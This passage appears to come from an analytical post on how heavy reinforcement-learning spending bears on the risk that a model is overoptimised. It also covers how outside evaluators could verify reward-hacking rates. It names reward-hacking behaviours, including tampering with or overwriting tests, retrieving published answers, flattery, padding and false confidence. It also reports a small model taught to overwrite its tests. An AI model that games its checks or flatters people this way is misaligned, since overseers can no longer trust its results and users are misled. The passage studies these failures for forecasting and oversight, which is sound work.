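Outsiders could verify some of this themselves. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the security incidents covers transcripts and lets staff share confidential information. A similar arrangement for training could let evaluators publish reward-hacking rates without publishing the environments. Developers of open models could go further and release checkpoints from partway through RL.

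### What a forecaster can infer from spending alone

A forecaster who knows only that a developer spent heavily on RL should raise the probability of overoptimisation slightly. If heavy spending is between 1.1 and 1.5 times as common among overoptimised models as among others, a 50% probability rises to between 52% and 60%. No study has measured that ratio, but the evidence does not support a much higher one. A forecast for a particular model should also start from a realistic base rate. If one model in ten is overoptimised, learning of heavy spending raises the probability from 10% to between 11% and 14%.

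A large increase in one developer's spending is stronger evidence of overoptimisation risk than a difference in spending between two developers, because more of the training recipe is likely to have stayed the same. The evidence is stronger still if the tasks and checks did not change, because the model then makes many more attempts at each task. If the developer also replaced its tasks, rebuilt its tests and added monitors, the same increase may not raise the risk at all.

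Forecasters can also use spending to decide which problems to check for. Heavy RL on coding is a reason to check for tampering with tests and retrieval of published answers, while heavy RL against a preference model is a reason to check for flattery, padding and false confidence. Spending does not show how often a model does any of these things, and low spending does not rule them out, since a 12-GPU-hour run was enough to teach a small model to overwrite its tests.
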